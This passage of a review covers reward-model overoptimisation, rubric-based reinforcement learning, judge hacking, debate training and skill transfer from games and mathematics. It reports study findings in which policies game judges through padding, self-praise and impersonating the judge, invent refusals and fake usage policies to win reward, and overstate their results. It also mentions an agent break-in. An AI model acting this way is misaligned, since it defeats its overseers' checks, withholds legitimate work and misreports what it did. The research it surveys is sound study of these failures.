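reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Each method has its own α and β.

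If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the quality of best-of-n answers is 1.6 at distance 2, peaks at 2.5 at distance 5, falls back to 1.6 at distance 8 and reaches zero at distance 10. At zero, the chosen answers are no better than the starting policy's ordinary ones, although their proxy score has kept rising. These values are invented to show the shape of the curve, and their scale is unrealistic. Distance is the square root of KL, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching distance 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. The largest experiment used 60,000, a distance of about 3.2.

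The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more slowly, because log d grows more slowly than d. But reinforcement learning also drifts much further for the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty limited how far the policy drifted, but true quality at any given distance was no better than without the penalty, so its effect was much like ending training early.

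### What later work confirms and revises

Those experiments used old, GPT-3-era models, but the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with modern models. When the proxy scored without reasoning first, its score again rose while the gold score eventually fell.

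Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of more human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

For small K this is √K, which is the distance d and agrees with the early rise in the older curves. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only about 0.7. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about 40%.

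Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula fitted closely, although log M without the square root did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested it with human annotators. Nor have they tested it on a policy they train, since their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

The rise and fall is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the ranking matters most among the very best answers. In its theoretical analysis, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest still gives nearly ideal results at moderate distances. This condition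 is hard to meet in practice, because excellent answers are rare in the data and become common only after training.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

A reward model gives one number with no explanation. A rubric breaks the judgement into a written list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model, called the judge, decides which ones an answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with a good reference answer as a guide. Each criterion's category sets its weight. The table shows an invented, shortened rubric for a question about a headache that has lasted three days.

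| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Mentions that overusing painkillers can cause headaches | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids recommending an unsafe dose | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, but its marks are harder to explain.

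Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, training with rubrics gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts separates the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's:

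| Information the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Rubrics therefore extend reinforcement learning to more tasks, but they work best when someone can already write a good answer.

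The HealthBench gains may be partly specific to the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would have done well in both. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but this objection doesn't apply to it because its questions have fixed answers.

### Gaming the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, looked for this problem. The team trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by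 weight, that all three outside judges rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria rejected by all three outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The medical model trained with that judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In 36% of its errors, the judge gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for example when an answer named one of two required drugs. In 35% it counted something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh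 as often.

A strong judge did not solve the problem with the rubric itself. The team asked the three outside judges to compare the original medical model with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

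The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the team did not test whether a different balance of criteria would prevent the decline. The judges that preferred the original model were language models, which agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

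Some exploits are easier to fix. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Adding two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks stopped this in the paper's experiments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the common exploits, and introduces a testbed that deliberately gives judges biases of this kind. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step so that a fixed template no longer earns a reliable reward, but this cannot add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

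Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They compared the probability the model assigned to its rubric-guided answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. When the gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking, the outside judges' scores had usually stopped rising too, but the weak judge's own score never indicated when to stop.

### An exact reward and seven degraded checkers

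Essays have no perfectly accurate score to compare a judge's score with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where such a score exists for both the answer and the reasons behind it. A set of rules allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it.

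There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The exact reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. If three features matter and the model cites them along with five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55 before any penalties.

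The researchers then built seven checkers with different faults, one of them at three levels of noise. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model with each checker for 150 steps and measured the exact score on rules the model had not seen. All copies started at 0.731. Where the last column gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Checker | Fault | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
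| Exact reward | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
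| Coarse | Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The models exploited the sufficiency and recall-only checkers. Neither penalises irrelevant features, so the models cited more and more of them, up to eight or nine of the ten. With the outcome-only checker, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every explanation already contained the right decision and every attempt in a group earned the same reward. Noise was harmful at 15% and above, but the models did not exploit it, and the noisy checkers' scores also fell. The coarse and out-of-date checkers gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little damage.

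The language-model judge did as well as the exact reward. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about how well a judge would score essays. The judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound. Exact code did the rest of the scoring.

The researchers could predict most of these outcomes before training by measuring how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. Among checkers that misranked explanations equally often, those that scored too high did more damage. When the team repeated the work with other software, models and settings, training with the sufficiency checker lowered the exact score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The drop was smaller than before, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with about 0.22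 in the original runs, and the team could not find out why. All the models had about four billion parameters, and the language-model judge was used in only one training run.

### A referee and a judge

A Go referee applies a scoring rule and does not need to play well. The rule is equally accurate for beginners and for programs stronger than any human, so more training makes a program more likely to win. A judge of essays, however, has to score the policy's current essays correctly, and these may be unlike any it has judged before. This suggests that the judge must improve as fast as the policy.

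In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested a version of this idea on school mathematics. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no answer key, and did not change during training. Across the 12 judge-policy pairings, no policy improved by more than four percentage points on new problems, and several became much worse. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang used correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges were not the only obstacle. Wang also saw no initial rise in true quality like the one Gao and colleagues had found.

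Judges much stronger than the policy were still gamed. One was 15 times as large as the policy, yet its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%. In a planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was gamed 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge with a smaller lead. Across the pairings of judge and policy, how much a judge was gamed by the end depended mainly on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more.

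A judge needs to be accurate on whatever answers training makes common, and even a weak policy can find the judge's errors, so "as fast as the policy" is not quite the right requirement, at least for small models. But twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap in ability between policy and judge, and none of the policies was clearly more capable than its judge.

A flaw in a judge also does no harm until the policy finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge that accepts any answer that lacks a box around the final result. One policy began to exploit this flaw after about 300 accepted examples. Another wrote only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. A more capable policy might still find more of a judge's flaws, even though Wang saw no such effect.

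### Retraining, combining and debating

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if each round behaves like the first, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulation that retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing returns.

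Those simulations used a gold model that was right by definition. People make mistakes, and retraining on their choices repeats any they do not notice. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected this.

Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes. Repeated votes from one judge mainly remove random variation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), eight votes from the same judge did not stop the policy from exploiting that judge. Even different judges can share a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges that shared one because they all followed the same incomplete rubric.

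Liu and colleagues trained policies with small judges that reasoned before giving a score. The policies learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. A much larger gold judge also gave them high scores, so the results at first looked excellent. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where a policy with eight billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding either of these larger judges to a panel would therefore have done little to stop the trick.

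Debate gives the judge an opponent's criticism as well as the answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had one model play both "Alice", who solved a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticised the solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Bob gained whatever share of the judge's votes Alice lost, so this brings back something like self-play.

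Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and accuracy declined. With Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the last two. Its greater advantage is stability, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

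Bob could game the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from Alice helped the weakened judge, though Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

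All these debates were about mathematics, where a criticism can point to a definite error. The researchers also had an answer key, so when Bob won almost every debate, they could tell that the judge was at fault. If a critic won almost every debate about essays, it would be much harder to tell whether the essays were poor or the critic had learned to fool the judge.

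## Whether skill from games and checkable problems shows up in open-ended work

A developer who cannot trust a judge of essays could train the model only on games or mathematics, where the reward is exact. The model might still pick up habits, such as considering each case in turn, that improve its essays. Many researchers have tested whether such training carries over to other tasks, but nearly all of their tests have answer keys, so they provide little direct evidence about work that only a person can judge.

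### Language models that play games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three simple text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Its only reward was the result of the game, and it saw no mathematics problems during this training. The team then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one general-knowledge benchmark. For comparison, they trained copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

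| Model | Average before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains from tic-tac-toe, poker and haggling, including the surprising ten-point gain, were all in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained two points or less. A base model may solve a problem and still lose the mark because it rambles or puts the answer where the scoring program doesn't look, so some of the improvement could come from learning to present an answer.

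One of SPIRAL's controls counts against the simplest version of this objection, that the model only learned to give answers in the required form. Training against an opponent that moved at random gave the same practice but did not improve the benchmark scores. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero to 62.5%, while in self-play it stayed near 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces the model to reason instead of exploiting one player's habits.

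They also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Both habits became more common as the benchmark scores rose, which fits the team's explanation but doesn't show that the habits caused the improvement.

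Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL with its official code and found no improvement on AMC-23, a set of 40 school contest problems. Their SPIRAL model scored 45%, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The five-point drop in the rerun is only two problems and may be due to chance, but the rerun does not support a gain of 19 points.

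Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins reinforces a trick that works only in one game ("King beats Queen") as much as a general method such as listing the cases and calculating their expected value. In training, they multiply each game's advantage by GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 1, of how general the reasoning was, and add a small bonus when the reasoning develops over the course of the game. The resulting model scored 60% on AMC-23 and raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, or three more problems out of 30. The reward now depends on GPT-4's judgment, which removes part of the appeal of training on games.

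### Format, teachers and ability already present

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative controls. A language model wrote 26 new games, and a second model reprogrammed each one from its description. The team rejected any game whose two versions produced different results. The student models first imitated Qwen3-32B playing these games, then trained by self-play. Other copies imitated the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, or imitated its game moves with the reasoning removed. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks.

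| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Moves without reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Reasoning on ordinary problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Reasoning on the new games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| The new games, then self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Learning the answer format isn't enough, since the models that copied only moves became much worse. But this control is harsh because it also taught them to answer without thinking. The third row provides better evidence, showing that copying the teacher's reasoning on ordinary problems brought most of the same gain, and a larger gain on Mistral-Nemo. So most of the improvement seems to come from learning a stronger model's way of reasoning, whatever the subject. Self-play, the part derived from AlphaZero, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

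About 1,000 recorded games provided nearly all the benefit of imitation, which suggests that the student was learning to use abilities it already had. Variety mattered more than quantity. With the number of recorded games fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the smallest model's average from 59.1 to 63.5.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. The original model and the three trained copies then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. The original model solved 56.0%, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the game copy 63.5%.

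Game training also cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 22.6% to 6.5%, so part of its gain came from finishing in time. Mathematics and programming training shortened answers too, so this doesn't explain the game-trained copy's lead. But its lead over the mathematics-trained copy is only 1.2 points, reversed under tighter length limits, and rests on one training run for each subject. The game-trained copy showed no clear change on competition mathematics or on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software and is the closest of these tests to paid work: its SWE-bench score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one version and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another.

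The remaining objection is that almost any training can bring out what a Qwen model already knows. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model improved when trained on completely random rewards, but that the gains largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME and did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced the effect only with a narrow range of prompts. With a broad range, random rewards barely helped or did harm. A large gain by a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a new skill, and the largest gains in both SPIRAL and GameSmith came from Qwen models.

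In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on artificial logic puzzles raised the average score on ordinary benchmarks by up to 8.1 points, from 49.4%. Neither imitation nor rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced the gain. Puzzles with only "if–then" statements added half a point, while the full gain required a richer logic that included statements about "all" and "some".

Skills also tend to transfer best to tasks that resemble the training. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that training on Snake, a grid-based game, helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while a game about rotating objects helped with angles and lengths. Training the model to imitate the same Snake data made it worse at mathematics. Skills from the two-player games in *MARSHAL* (2025) carried over to systems in which several language models work together. But *Compositional Reasoning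 in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on formal problems about data structures and found only modest gains on similar problems written in everyday language. If rewording reduces the gains that much, training on formal puzzles probably helps even less with writing a persuasive essay.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers have trained far more models on mathematics than on games. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 such models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that many models' gains in mathematics did not transfer to other subjects. Gains transferred more consistently in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions.

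They then compared the two methods by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, while the other wrote its own solutions and received a reward for right answers. Each average below covers four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
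| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 in the second row. Most of this comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without it, the index would be about 15.

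The formatting objection is easiest to check on ACPBench. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues on the same collection of problems. They measured a score of 54.3 before training and 66.1 afterwards. The two teams' scores for the trained model are close, but their scores for the untrained model differ by more than 40 points, so most of the gain Huan and colleagues reported probably reflects how they administered the test.

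Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions. "RL" in the table stands for reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, imitation | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
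| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

Reinforcement learning still does less damage than imitation, but it no longer looks like a general improvement. It made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions, a skill that most open-ended work needs.

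Formatting problems probably also exaggerate the measured harm from imitation. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of exactly zero suggests that the models stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read, not that they lost the ability to judge.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning makes a language model use the strategies that succeed across the training problems more often, in the same proportions to one another as before. Suppose a language model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only A and B succeed across the mathematics problems it is trained on. After training, it uses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never, so it does better on a new task that needs B but fails on one that needs C. Imitation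 keeps only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated, so it can eliminate more of them.

Their data roughly fit this account. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question, so training also made some rare strategies common.

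None of these benchmarks tests essay writing or giving advice. AlpacaEval comes closer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used only checkable problems, did far worse on it than R1, which was also trained on ordinary writing and with a reward model.

### Two measures of open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 in "Remote Labor Index", and the best agent then succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

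In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a much weaker result in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

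This is the opposite of what verifier's law would suggest at first sight. Success rose sixteenfold in 13 months on freelance work, which has no exact score, while the models achieved little of the training method's gain, which anyone can measure. The likely reason is that a client's brief usually calls for a competent version of something people have made many times before, while the Epoch task required an idea that was new to the models, and each idea took a costly experiment to test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar difficulty. Its researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and a budget of thousands of dollars. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

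Neither measure isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The agents of October 2025 and November 2026 differ in many ways, including size, the text they learned from, the human examples they imitated, their tools and how long they could work. Their developers may also have trained them directly on similar projects, with rubrics or human ratings as the reward, in which case the improvement would not be transfer. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough to separate these causes. The Epoch result is equally weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because nobody tested the same models without it. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, using rewards from checkable problems for only one, and have people grade their freelance work without knowing which copy produced it. Nobody has published such a comparison for either measure.

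### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton, in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", want agents to practise in the real world on the tasks that matter rather than rely on transfer. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarises their history of AI as three eras: simulation, with AlphaGo; human data, with GPT-3; and experience, which they date from AlphaProof in 2024. In the third era, an agent would keep learning over a long period instead of answering separate questions. Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions, and it would not have to reason in human terms.

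Silver and Sutton propose turning a vague wish into a reward with a neural network that takes in both events in the world and the user's reactions. If someone wants to get fitter, the network might start by rewarding the agent for changes in resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the person later complains of exhaustion, the network would change how much each measurement counts. The agent would learn every day from plentiful measurements, while a small amount of human feedback would determine which ones it pursued. They argue that people could correct a bad goal this way before it did great harm, though they accept that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

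Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience without human data. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, is the best precedent. Later results are less encouraging, because AlphaStar depended on human games and every language model in the game experiments above had learned from human text before playing any games.

Sutton himself argued in 2026 that the world is far more complex than any simulator, which makes the bet look even harder. If so, an agent trained in simulation will keep meeting situations that the simulation left out, and will have to keep learning after its release. Learning in the real world avoids this problem but is slower. An agent that advises on careers might wait years to find out whether one piece of advice was good.

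The same complexity makes a reward hard to specify. User feedback can correct a bad measurement only if the user notices the damage, and an agent can earn good feedback by hiding the damage or by pleasing the user. The Alignment Forum response *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* argues that Silver and Sutton leave this problem open. It predicted that developers would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas, because feedback against lying is as easy to give as feedback on a mathematics answer. Its concern is with future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning, the kind Silver and Sutton want to build.

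The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 already makes the optimism about existing models look premature. Those agents had a task with a definite score, and their developer was supervising them. An AI fitness coach that learns for years from one person's heart rate and moods would have a much vaguer goal, and often only that person would be there to notice when it goes wrong.
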